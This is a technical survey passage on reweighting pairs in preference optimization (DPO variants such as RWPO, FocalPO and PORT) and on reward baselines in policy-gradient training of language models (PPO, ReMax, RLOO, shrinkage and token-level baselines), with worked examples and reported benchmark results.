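If the weight doesn't depend on the label, $a_1 = a_2$ and the optimum is still $q = p$. If the policy can fit all pairs at once, such a weight changes only the path training takes to the optimum. Otherwise, it also affects which pairs the policy fits best. A weight that depends on the label moves the optimum even for a single pair. For example, if $a_1$ is twice $a_2$ and $p = 0.73$, the optimum is $q = 0.84$.

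Moving the optimum can be useful when labels are noisy. If a fifth of all labels are flipped, a response that people prefer 90% of the time wins only 74% of recorded comparisons. Giving its wins about 3.2 times the weight of its losses restores the original odds. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that, with ideal weights, the optimum on noisy labels equals DPO's optimum on clean ones. But the ideal weights depend on the clean preference, which is unobserved. The paper estimates it from the policy's implicit margin, so the estimate's accuracy depends on what the policy has already learned. It then trains a small network to turn the sum and difference of the two implicit rewards into a weight.

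### Reward gaps

Ordinary preference losses record which response won and discard by how much. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, put the reward gap back with the weight

$$a = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\Delta r}{\overline{\Delta r}}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the pair's reward gap, $\overline{\Delta r}$ is the average gap in the batch, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 1 in the main experiments. They call the method RWPO. The policies are not language models. They solve routing and knapsack problems one choice at a time, and a program computes each solution's reward exactly. In the orienteering problem, for example, the policy plans a route that collects as much prize value as possible within a travel budget.

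Zhang and colleagues motivate the weight with two pairs. Their margin is 0.05 times the difference in log-probability between the two solutions, with no reference policy. The last column below applies RWPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ to a batch that contains only these pairs:

| Pair | Reward gap | Log-probability difference | Logistic weight | Weight with RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
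| Near-tie | 0.01 | −50 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Without RWPO, the near-tie gets almost twice the weight of a pair whose reward gap is a thousand times larger. RWPO gives the two pairs roughly equal weight, while a policy gradient would give the pair with the larger gap 1,000 times as much weight as the near-tie. Because $a$ is never below 1, RWPO can increase the weight of pairs with large gaps but can't reduce the weight of near-ties to almost nothing.

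With exact rewards, the better solution is always preferred, so the basic loss keeps widening the margin whatever the weight, and RWPO changes only the path of training. The version used in the main experiments also changes the optimum by adding a loss for the reverse order of every pair, with a weight of 1. The best margin becomes $\log(1 + \lambda\,\Delta r/\overline{\Delta r})$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a pair with an average reward gap should reach a preference probability of 0.6 and a near-tie should stay close to 0.5, so the gap works like a soft label.

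The ablation on 100-node orienteering problems gives these prize totals after 20 epochs:

| $\lambda$ | Best route | Mean over routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.29 | 30.82 |
| 0.5 | 32.82 | 31.59 |
| 1 | 32.12 | 30.75 |
| 2 | 32.54 | 31.09 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that gap weighting consistently beats $\lambda = 0$, but the run at $\lambda = 1$ did worse. The uneven results suggest that runs differ by about as much as the gain. The $\lambda = 0$ row is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, the two-way loss at $\lambda = 0$ contains no information about which solution is better, yet the policy learned good routes. Zhang and colleagues call it a purely ordinal baseline, so it was probably ordinary preference optimization. The evidence for weighting is clearer on 50-node problems, where the $\lambda = 0$ run peaked at 15.95 and fell to 12.26 by epoch 50, while the run at 0.5 reached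 16.11.

Unweighted training and RWPO performed almost equally on problems of the size they trained on, scoring 33.26 and 33.29 on 100-node orienteering. But on 500 nodes, without further training, the unweighted policy scored 35.7 and RWPO 74.9, compared with 65.1 for POMO, a policy-gradient solver. On 500-item knapsack problems, POMO scored 128.3, RWPO 126.5, and the unweighted policy 108.8. Ignoring the size of the reward gap evidently hurt generalization here, but the reverse-order loss also stops margins from growing without limit, so the weights may not account for all of RWPO's advantage over the unweighted policy.

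Zhang and colleagues list the need for exact rewards as a limitation. In RLHF the gap comes from a reward model, and errors in that model would distort both the label and the weight. Gap weights may also help more in RLHF, because near-ties have the least reliable labels, but these experiments can't test that because they have no label noise.

### Pairs that the policy orders wrongly

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, argue for reducing DPO's emphasis on pairs that the policy orders against the label. They cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model misorders before training, despite the weight it gives them. FocalPO multiplies DPO's loss by $q^\gamma$, where $q = \sigma(m)$ is the policy's implied probability of the recorded preference. Differentiating $-q^\gamma \log q$ gives a pair weight, without the factor $\beta$, of

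$$\sigma(-m)\,q^\gamma\,(1 + \gamma \log q)$$

Liu and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.05$. They also tested the opposite change, multiplying the loss by $1-q$ to emphasize misordered pairs. The three weights are:

| Margin $m$ | DPO | FocalPO | Opposite variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.642 | 1.035 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.708 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.423 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.028 |
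| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0006 |

At $\gamma = 0.05$, FocalPO still gives more weight to incorrectly ranked pairs than to correctly ranked ones, though the difference is smaller than under DPO. Its weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, and a pair at −4 has 36 times the weight of one at 4, compared with 55 times under DPO. This effect is weaker than Liu and colleagues' claim that FocalPO gives the highest weight to margins near zero and shifts the focus to correctly ranked pairs. FocalPO also moves the optimum, because it shrinks the weight of whichever label is less likely under the policy. If 90% of labels favour one response, the optimal probability of preferring that response is 0.90 under DPO and 0.92 under FocalPO.

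With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, FocalPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 48.2% to 54.7%, and the score on Arena-Hard from 33.1 to 34.6. With a Mistral model, the gains were about two points on AlpacaEval 2 and under one on Arena-Hard. The opposite variant, which gives misordered pairs more weight than DPO does, did worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for focusing on correctly ordered pairs. But the opposite variant raises the weight ratio between margins of −4 and 4 from 55 to about 1,600, a far bigger change than FocalPO's. Its result shows that a drastic increase in emphasis on misordered pairs hurts, but is weak evidence about the effect of a mild increase.

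The disagreement between DPO and FocalPO turns on how likely a misordered pair is to be mislabelled. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped and the policy's margin matches the clean preference, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{flipped}) = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}{\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}$$

If 10% of labels are flipped and the margins accurately reflect what people prefer, the probability that a pair's label was flipped is 10% at a margin of 0, 45% at −2 and 86% at −4. A badly misordered pair then deserves little weight. But early in training the margins reflect little of what people prefer, so a negative margin is weak evidence against the label, and reducing the pair's weight discards corrections that the policy needs.

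Experiments mostly favour caution about training on difficult pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranked examples by validation loss and found that DPO did better without the difficult ones, for all four architectures and both datasets tested. Removing them mattered more than ordering the rest from easy to hard. The benefit was larger on the dataset with known labelling errors, as expected if wrong labels caused some of the difficulty. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) defines difficulty as a small gap in quality scores. Plain DPO did worse on 5,000 close pairs than on 5,000 clear ones, but the paper argues for training on close pairs differently instead of discarding them, citing work in which filtering them out harmed performance on trustworthiness tasks. Close pairs may still be ordered correctly, so neither result settles how to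 treat a pair with a large negative margin.

Deliberately flipping some labels lets researchers check whether a method finds the bad ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* did this with a language model, and 26–51% of the method's total correction fell on flipped pairs, 1.7 to 2.6 times what chance would give. At most half of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped, so it reduced their weight instead of reversing their labels. At every flip rate, the resulting policy beat DPO trained on clean labels. Correcting for flipped labels can't fully explain this result, because the clean data had no flipped labels.

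### Uncertain rewards

Another approach uses a separate estimate of how uncertain each reward is. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, start from offline reinforcement learning, where methods often subtract an uncertainty $u$ from the reward so that the policy avoids responses that might be overrated. Repeating the DPO derivation with $r - u$ in place of $r$ changes the pair weight to

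$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-m - (u_w - u_l)\big)$$

If the preferred response is more uncertain than the rejected one, both the pair's weight and the margin at which training stops fall. If both responses are equally uncertain, the penalty cancels, so an ambiguous pair keeps its full weight.

To prevent this cancellation, Houliston and colleagues multiply the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the loss, each implicit reward is then multiplied by $e^{u/\tau}$. This makes updates smaller for only some uncertain pairs, although they describe it as doing so for uncertain pairs in general. If both responses are equally uncertain and $e^{u/\tau} = 1.3$, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(1.3\,m)$, which is DPO with a 30% larger $\beta$ for that pair. With the original $\beta$ left out, the weight falls from 0.119 to 0.090 at a margin of 2, but rises from 0.5 to 0.65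 at a margin of 0 and from 0.881 to 1.21 at −2. A mislabelled pair with a negative margin therefore gets a larger update. The larger $\beta$ does, however, change the optimum by keeping the final policy closer to the reference on uncertain pairs.

If the uncertainties differ, the normalizing term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is also multiplied by two different factors and no longer cancels, so the loss that omits it only approximates the stated objective. Houliston and colleagues also derive a version that adds the sum $u_w + u_l$ to the margin, which does lower the weight from the first step. They tested their methods on GPT-2 Medium, a small model even in 2024, and report better overall performance than DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data.

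*TUR-DPO* (2026) tested uncertainty weights on mathematics problems with randomly flipped labels. Its win-rate lead over DPO grew from 4.1 points with clean labels to 9.2 points with 30% of labels flipped. The method also has a topology-aware component, so the comparison with plain DPO does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty weights.

### Token weights and their controls

DPO penalizes a rejected response as a whole, including correct material such as valid calculations before a final error. GAW-PO, which Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, propose, reduces the penalty on tokens that seem useful. Before training, it computes how well each rejected token's gradient aligns with the gradient of the preferred response and with the average gradient of all preferred responses. With $k_t$ as the larger of these two dot products, the token's weight is

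$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{k_t}{\max_{t'}|k_{t'}|}\right)$$

A token whose gradient points the same way as the preferred text's gradient gets a low weight, because penalizing it would also make that text less likely. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. In the update, $\sum_t w_t\, s_{l,t}$ replaces $s_l$, where $s_{l,t}$ is the score vector of token $t$ in the rejected text.

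GAW-PO was far more stable than DPO at small values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.002$, DPO lost almost all its performance on 11 benchmarks, while GAW-PO had its best average. But GAW-PO both gives tokens different weights and roughly halves the total penalty on rejected responses, so the smaller penalty alone might explain its stability. To test this, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls. One gives every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights. The other draws each token's weight at random between 0 and 1.

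| Weights at $\beta = 0.002$ | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aligned | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 |

The uniform weight recovered much of the stability. A little algebra suggests why:

$$s_w - 0.489\,s_l = 0.489\,(s_w - s_l) + 0.511\,s_w$$

The update is about half the usual contrast plus a direct push to raise the preferred response's probability. Because of this push, the update differs from simply lowering the learning rate, and Adam can't undo it by rescaling. The objective also changes. When the two responses are identical, DPO's gradient is zero, but this update still raises their probability. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore describe their loss as a surrogate rather than an exact form of the KL-penalised objective.

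The gradient-aligned weights beat the uniform ones by 2.09 points and the random ones by 3.36, so how the weights are distributed among tokens matters as well as their average. HumanEval+ accounts for more than half of each difference, and on the other ten benchmarks the lead over uniform weights averages 1.0 point. The random weights are more spread out than GAW-PO's, which by itself lowers the effective sample size. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights among the tokens would be a cleaner control because it would preserve their average and spread.

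The controls are more informative than the paper's headline result, in which GAW-PO beat DPO by 0.97 points at $\beta = 0.1$ but used a learning rate five times as high. The runs across different values of $\beta$ used the same learning rate for both methods.

### The bias that reweighting adds

Even a weight that correctly identifies noisy pairs can make the expected update worse. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, split the error into two parts. Let $g$ be the gradient on clean labels with equal weights, $g_w$ the gradient on clean labels with the added weights, and $\tilde g_w$ the gradient on noisy labels with the added weights. Then

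$$\tilde g_w - g = \underbrace{(\tilde g_w - g_w)}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{(g_w - g)}_{\text{reweighting}}$$

Reducing the weight of noisy pairs shrinks the first part. The second part would exist even if every label were right.

A small example shows how they trade off. Take two equally common kinds of pair with perpendicular contrast directions of length 1. People always prefer the same response in each pair, but 30% of the labels on the second kind are flipped. Give the second kind half the weight of the first, with the weights averaging 1. The table shows the expected DPO update along the two directions, without the factor $\beta$, when the policy's probability for the better response is 0.5 and when it is 0.95:

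| | Start, $q = 0.5$ | Later, $q = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.025, 0.025) |
| Noisy labels, equal weights | (0.25, 0.10) | (0.025, −0.125) |
| Noisy labels, reweighted | (0.33, 0.07) | (0.033, −0.083) |
| Size of bias, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Size of bias, reweighted | 0.20 | 0.11 |

At the start of training, the average update from the noisy pairs still points in the right direction but is too small, so reducing their weight makes the bias worse. Giving them 2.5 times their original weight would remove the bias but multiply the variance of their contributions by 6.25. Later, the correctly labeled pairs among them add little to the update and the flipped ones add most of it, so a lower weight helps.

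Zhu and colleagues derive a matching condition for when slightly reducing the weight of risky pairs lowers the bias. With a constant flip rate, the condition holds when that rate exceeds the policy's average probability for the wrong order, so it fails near the start of training for any flip rate below one half. If flips follow a Bradley-Terry model, it holds when annotators are less certain than the policy. By minimising an upper bound on the total bias, they obtain a weight proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert)$, where $\eta$ is the pair's flip probability, $\delta_t$ is the log-ratio difference between the two responses' tokens at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise risky tokens.

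Both $\eta$ and the gradient norm are hard to observe, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all token probabilities in the batch and, at each position, subtracts the preferred token's percentile from the rejected token's to get a difference $d$. The weight is $1.5e^{-0.3d}$. The substitute has a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it captures about a fifth of the variation. The theory also assumes that swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, but swapping them reverses the sign of $d$. PORT's weight therefore depends on which response is labeled as preferred and can move the optimum.

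With 30% of labels flipped, a Llama 2 model trained with PORT had a win rate of 67.6% on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 56.8% for DPO. On Qwen3-4B, PORT reached 53.6%, compared with 46.3% for DPO and 53.8% for SamS, which selects the pairs to train on. PORT's weights range from 1.11 to 2.02, so it never reduces a token's weight below DPO's. A uniform weight of 1.5 would be the same as raising $\beta$ by half. Comparing PORT with DPO at that larger $\beta$ would separate the effect of the token pattern from the effect of scale, as the uniform control does for GAW-PO, but the paper doesn't include this baseline.

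### Weights that correlate with the gradient

The reweighting part of the bias has a simple general form. If $h$ is a pair's contribution to the update and $a$ its added weight, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a h] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[h] + \mathrm{Cov}(a, h)$$

If the weight is uncorrelated with $h$, weighting changes only the length of the expected update. Otherwise, the covariance between the weight and $h$ adds a term that can also change its direction. In the example above, all the noisy pairs had the same contrast direction, so reducing their weight also reduced the policy's training in that direction. If the noisy and clean pairs had contained the same mix of directions, the lower weight would have reduced the label noise without distorting the clean gradient.

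Some methods are designed to produce this covariance. Choosing which pairs to train on gives the others a weight of zero, and *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* chooses pairs whose DPO update should raise a separate score of how well the text suits a particular user. Computing that alignment exactly would require a gradient for every response, so the paper instead assumes that the score vectors of different responses are nearly perpendicular and equally long. Under this assumption, the expected improvement at the start of training is proportional to the gap between the two responses' user scores, so the rule favours pairs with a large gap. Without this selection, DPO can keep reducing its loss while the text suits the user less.

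## Subtracting a baseline

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward $r$ makes an update less noisy without changing the expected update. Each response then contributes its advantage times its score vector, $(r-b)\,s$, instead of $r\,s$. Reweighting pairs can also reduce noise, but it often changes the expected update.

### Why the expected update stays the same

For a fixed prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\,s] = \mathbb{E}[r\,s] - \mathbb{E}[b\,s]$$

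The first term on the right is the policy gradient. If $b$ is independent of the sampled response, the second term factors into $\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, which is zero because the score vector averages to zero under the policy. So subtracting any such baseline leaves the expected update unchanged.

A baseline may therefore depend on the prompt, on rewards from earlier batches, or on other responses to the same prompt. It can also differ from token to token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the proof to each token separately. Given the text so far, the next token's score vector averages to zero, so that token's baseline can depend on everything before it.

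The baseline can't depend on the response itself. If $b = r$, every advantage is zero and the policy never changes. A network that predicts the reward from the whole response causes a less obvious version of this problem. It would predict a low reward for a bad response, and subtracting that prediction would cancel much of the penalty.

### The baseline with the least variance

The variance of one response's contribution is

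$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2 \lVert s\rVert^2\big] - \lVert g\rVert^2$$

Only the first term depends on $b$. Setting its derivative, $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\lVert s\rVert^2]$, to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

This is an average reward, with each response weighted by the squared length of its score vector. Responses with longer score vectors count more because the update multiplies their advantages by those vectors.

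*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also gives the exact cost of using any other baseline. The variance rises by

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2\,(b-b^*)^2$$

In the toy policy with rewards of 11 and 10, both score vectors have length 0.5, so $b^*$ is the plain mean, 10.5. As before, both responses then contribute exactly the true gradient, 0.25, so the variance is zero. With no baseline, the formula gives an excess of $0.25 \times 10.5^2 = 27.56$, which is all of REINFORCE's variance. With more than two possible responses, a single baseline usually can't make every contribution equal, so some variance remains.

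### When the mean reward is good enough

The optimal baseline and the mean reward differ by

$$b^* - \mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\lVert s\rVert^2)}{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

The mean is therefore optimal only when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score vector. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the mean by treating the two as independent. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls the mean a heuristic with little formal justification. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) proves that the average reward is the best constant baseline, but only in the limit of an endless task without discounting.

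The toy policy shows what the difference can cost. Raise the probability of A to 0.9, which changes the score vectors to 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. The true gradient is now 0.09:

| Baseline | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | −9.0 | 9.18 |
| Mean reward, 10.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.058 |
| Optimal, 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

B is rare and has a long score vector, so the optimal baseline is close to B's reward. The mean reward is far from this optimum, but subtracting it still removes over 99% of the variance, because nearly all the variance came from the offset of 10. This fits Greensmith and colleagues' finding, reported in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), that a baseline near the expected return gives most of the available reduction.

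Without the offset, subtracting the mean can increase the variance. If the rewards were 1 and 0, the variance would be 0.0009 with no baseline, but it would still be 0.058, or 64 times as much, with the mean reward of 0.9 as the baseline. The mean is a safe choice for a learned reward because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. The case for it is weaker for right-or-wrong rewards on prompts that the policy nearly always answers correctly.

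Han and Hu (2026) argue in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the mean reward may be far from the optimal baseline for language models. The squared length of the score vector grows with the number of tokens, and reward often correlates with response length. But the size and sign of the correlation between reward and the score vector's squared length are hard to guess, because a long response of predictable tokens can have a shorter score vector than a brief, surprising one.

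### Five sources for the baseline

No algorithm has access to the exact mean or to $b^*$, so each has to estimate one of them. The main methods differ in what the estimate costs and whether it biases the update:

| Source of the baseline | Extra cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Value network (PPO) | A second network, often as large as the policy | None at $\lambda = 1$, then grows with the network's errors |
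| Greedy response (ReMax) | One more response per prompt, used only for its reward | None |
| Other responses in the group (RLOO) | At least two responses per prompt | None |
| Group mean shrunk towards the batch mean | As for RLOO, plus a few averages | None |
| Weighted group mean for each token | As for RLOO, plus a sum over token probabilities | Of order $1/G$ |

### Value networks and generalized advantage estimation

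PPO's value network predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Its prediction just before token $t$ is $V_t$. Subtracting $V_t$ from the final reward does not bias the gradient estimate, even if the prediction is poor, because the network makes the prediction before the policy draws token $t$.

PPO usually goes further and lets predictions stand in for part of the reward. Leaving out the KL penalty, the temporal-difference error of a token is the change in the prediction, $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$. For the last token, $T$, the actual reward replaces the next prediction, so $\delta_T = r - V_T$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines these errors with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

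$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

Suppose a response has three tokens, the network predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 before them, and the final reward is 0:

| Token | $\delta_t$ | $A_t$ at $\lambda=0$ | $A_t$ at $\lambda=0.5$ | $A_t$ at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.6 |
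| 3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and each token's advantage is the final reward minus $V_t$. At $\lambda = 0$, only the last token gets a negative advantage. This is correct if the response was going well until then. If the network's predictions were too high, the update reinforces two tokens that led to a failure.

Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce variance because they give less weight to the randomness of later tokens. With a perfect value network, the errors $\delta_t$ are uncorrelated. If each has variance $v$, the first token's advantage in a 60-token response has a variance of $60v$ at $\lambda=1$, about $10v$ at 0.95, and $v$ at 0. But at $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only 5% in that advantage, and in a response of 1,000 tokens the weight is practically zero. The advantages of early tokens then depend almost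 entirely on the value network's predictions.

Choi and colleagues estimate that the value network also roughly doubles memory use and optimization compute. Their method, POISE, replaces the network with a linear regression on the policy's internal activations, which the policy computes anyway. A baseline predicted from a response's own activations would bias that response's update, so POISE samples two responses per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the other's activations. In their tests, POISE had lower gradient variance than DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

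### A greedy response

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) dropped the value network from RLHF in *ReMax*. Their baseline is the reward of a greedy response, which takes the most likely token at every step (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). That response depends only on the prompt and the policy, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

The greedy response's reward may not be close to the mean, however. In the example with A at probability 0.9, the greedy response is A, so the baseline is 11 and the variance is 0.073, compared with 0.058 when the baseline is the mean. This is still far below the 9.18 without a baseline, but it requires generating an extra response that contributes no score vector.

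### Other responses in the group

RLOO's baseline for response $i$, the mean reward $b_i$ of the other $G-1$ responses, doesn't contain $r_i$, so the proof of unbiasedness applies.

The mean of the whole group, $\bar r$, does contain $r_i$. Splitting it into the response's own reward and the rest gives

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{G}\,r_i + \frac{G-1}{G}\,b_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

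Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the dependence on $r_i$ changes the length of the RLOO update and not its direction.

The term $c_3/(G(G-1))$ in RLOO's variance comes from estimating the mean with a few responses. Han and Hu give the constant:

$$c_3 = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$$

The penalty from the noisy estimate falls roughly as $1/G^2$, where $G$ is the group size, while the penalty for aiming at the mean instead of $b^*$ falls only as $1/G$. With eight responses in the 0.9 example, the noisy estimate adds 0.0003 and the wrong target adds 0.0072. Correcting the target requires a different baseline.

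### Borrowing from other prompts

Algorithms usually sample few responses per prompt but many prompts per batch. The batch mean is much less noisy than the mean of one group, but it is wrong for prompts that are unusually easy or hard. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, a paper first posted in November 2025, combine the two:

$$b_i = (1-\kappa)\,(\text{mean of the other responses}) + \kappa\,(\text{mean of the other prompts})$$

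For a large batch, the best weight is $\kappa = v/(v+u)$, where $v$ is the sampling variance of the leave-one-out mean and $u$ is the variance of the true mean rewards across prompts. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the average variance within a prompt is 0.16, and $u$ is 0.09. With four responses per prompt, $v = 0.16/3 = 0.053$ and $\kappa$ is 0.37. This shrinkage cuts the baseline's mean squared error by the same share, 37%. With eight responses, $\kappa$ and the reduction in error both fall to 20%. The method estimates $\kappa$ from the other prompts in the batch, so the update stays unbiased.

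In four comparisons, gradient variance was lower with shrinkage baselines than with RLOO, by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1%. Better baselines alone can't easily explain the largest figure. If reward and score length are unrelated, even using each prompt's exact mean reward as the baseline would reduce RLOO's variance by only about $1/G$, or half for groups of two. The figures come from separate training runs, whose policies diverge and may differ in noise for other reasons. A second test avoids this problem by comparing both methods on saved copies of the policy. It also favored shrinkage, whose updates were closer than RLOO's to a gradient estimated from many samples.

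Zeng and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward model. Shrinkage achieved higher win rates than RLOO, with 56.7% versus 55.3% on the original Arena-Hard, 7.4% versus 5.6% on its second version, and 23.4% versus 20.2% on creative writing. With right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K, averaged over five random seeds, shrinkage beat the best of five competing baselines by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the number of responses. ReMax performed only modestly in that comparison.

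Learned rewards are harder for this method to handle because, unlike RLOO, it doesn't cancel each prompt's arbitrary offset. However, widely differing offsets increase $u$, which lowers $\kappa$ and moves the baseline back towards RLOO's.

Other methods use information from outside the group so that they need fewer samples. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) samples one response per prompt and predicts the prompt's mean reward from a weighted average of other prompts' rewards. The weights come from responses that the reference policy generated before training. This baseline's squared error was 69% lower than that of the batch mean, and also lower than that of a group mean from eight responses. The variance of the gradient falls by less than the baseline's error does, because much of that variance would remain even with a perfect baseline.

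Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running estimate of each prompt's success rate and discount old results faster when the policy has changed more. They use the estimate from before the current response as the baseline, which keeps the policy update unbiased. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored an average of 3.4 points higher on five mathematics benchmarks than with GRPO. The method also rescales advantages differently and chooses uncertain prompts more often, so the gain may not come from the baseline alone.

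A small bias can be worth accepting. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the group mean with a frozen value model's prediction and gives the prediction less weight when the two disagree. This baseline depends on the response's own reward, and its bias is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ responses with rewards of −1 or 1. For four responses, the bound is 0.5, a quarter of the reward range, so the evidence that the bias is harmless comes from the experiments. The paper reports gains of more than 10% over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks.

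### A separate baseline for each token

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) applies the formula for $b^*$ token by token. At position $t$, the baseline is an average of the group's rewards, with each response weighted by the sum of the squared lengths of its score vectors over tokens 1 to $t$. Which of two responses has the larger weight can therefore change as $t$ increases.

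Computing these lengths exactly would take a backward pass for every token. The method instead uses the gradient with respect to the network's output scores, whose squared length is

$$1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A token chosen at a probability of 0.99 has a value near zero. One of two equally likely tokens has a value of 0.5. The policy has already computed the probabilities, so the extra cost is small.

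Despite its name, the baseline is optimal only under strong assumptions. The derivation assumes that the score vectors of different tokens in a response point in similar directions. This can't hold on average, because each token's score vector averages to zero given the preceding text, so its inner product with any earlier token's score vector does too. The derivation also drops a term that would pull the baseline towards the plain mean, especially for early tokens. The practical version includes each response in its own baseline, which introduces a bias. With the group mean, this bias is a simple rescaling, but here it is not, because the weights differ.

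The results are nevertheless strong. These are the best scores each method reached in training on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. AIME is a competition for secondary-school students:

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, with Python | AIME 2024, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 18.5 | 27.6 |
| One optimal baseline per prompt | 30.1 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 30.6 |
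| Token-level | 30.3 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 41.5 |

The third row uses an estimate of $b^*$ for the whole response. It outperforms RLOO, which suggests that replacing $b^*$ with the plain mean hurts performance here. With the token-level baseline, groups of four did about as well as groups of 32 while generating about two thirds fewer tokens.

Li and colleagues plot lower and steadier gradient variance for their method, but they compute that variance with the same approximation that sets the baseline's weights. Training collapsed with RLOO and GRPO but not with the token-level baseline, which is more independent evidence for the method. They also tested response length as an easier-to-compute substitute for the score vector's squared length. Training with this substitute collapsed early, and within a group, some longer responses had shorter score vectors.

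### Short responses in 2024 and long ones since

The first systematic comparison for RLHF seemed to show that variance hardly mattered. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data using PPO with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, the setting with the most variance and the least bias, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. Their explanation is that a pretrained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients are much less noisy than those of the randomly initialised policies PPO was developed for.

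They also compared whole algorithms. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO's value network, $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
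| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

These results are evidence against accepting bias in exchange for lower variance, but not against using baselines. The $\lambda = 1$ run still subtracted the value network's prediction. On every task, RLOO, which computes a separate baseline for each prompt, beat REINFORCE with a single running average, though part of its lead came from averaging over more responses per prompt. The gap between PPO and the other methods may overstate the harm from bias, since PPO's dialogue answers with Llama had shrunk to 16 tokens on average, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses.

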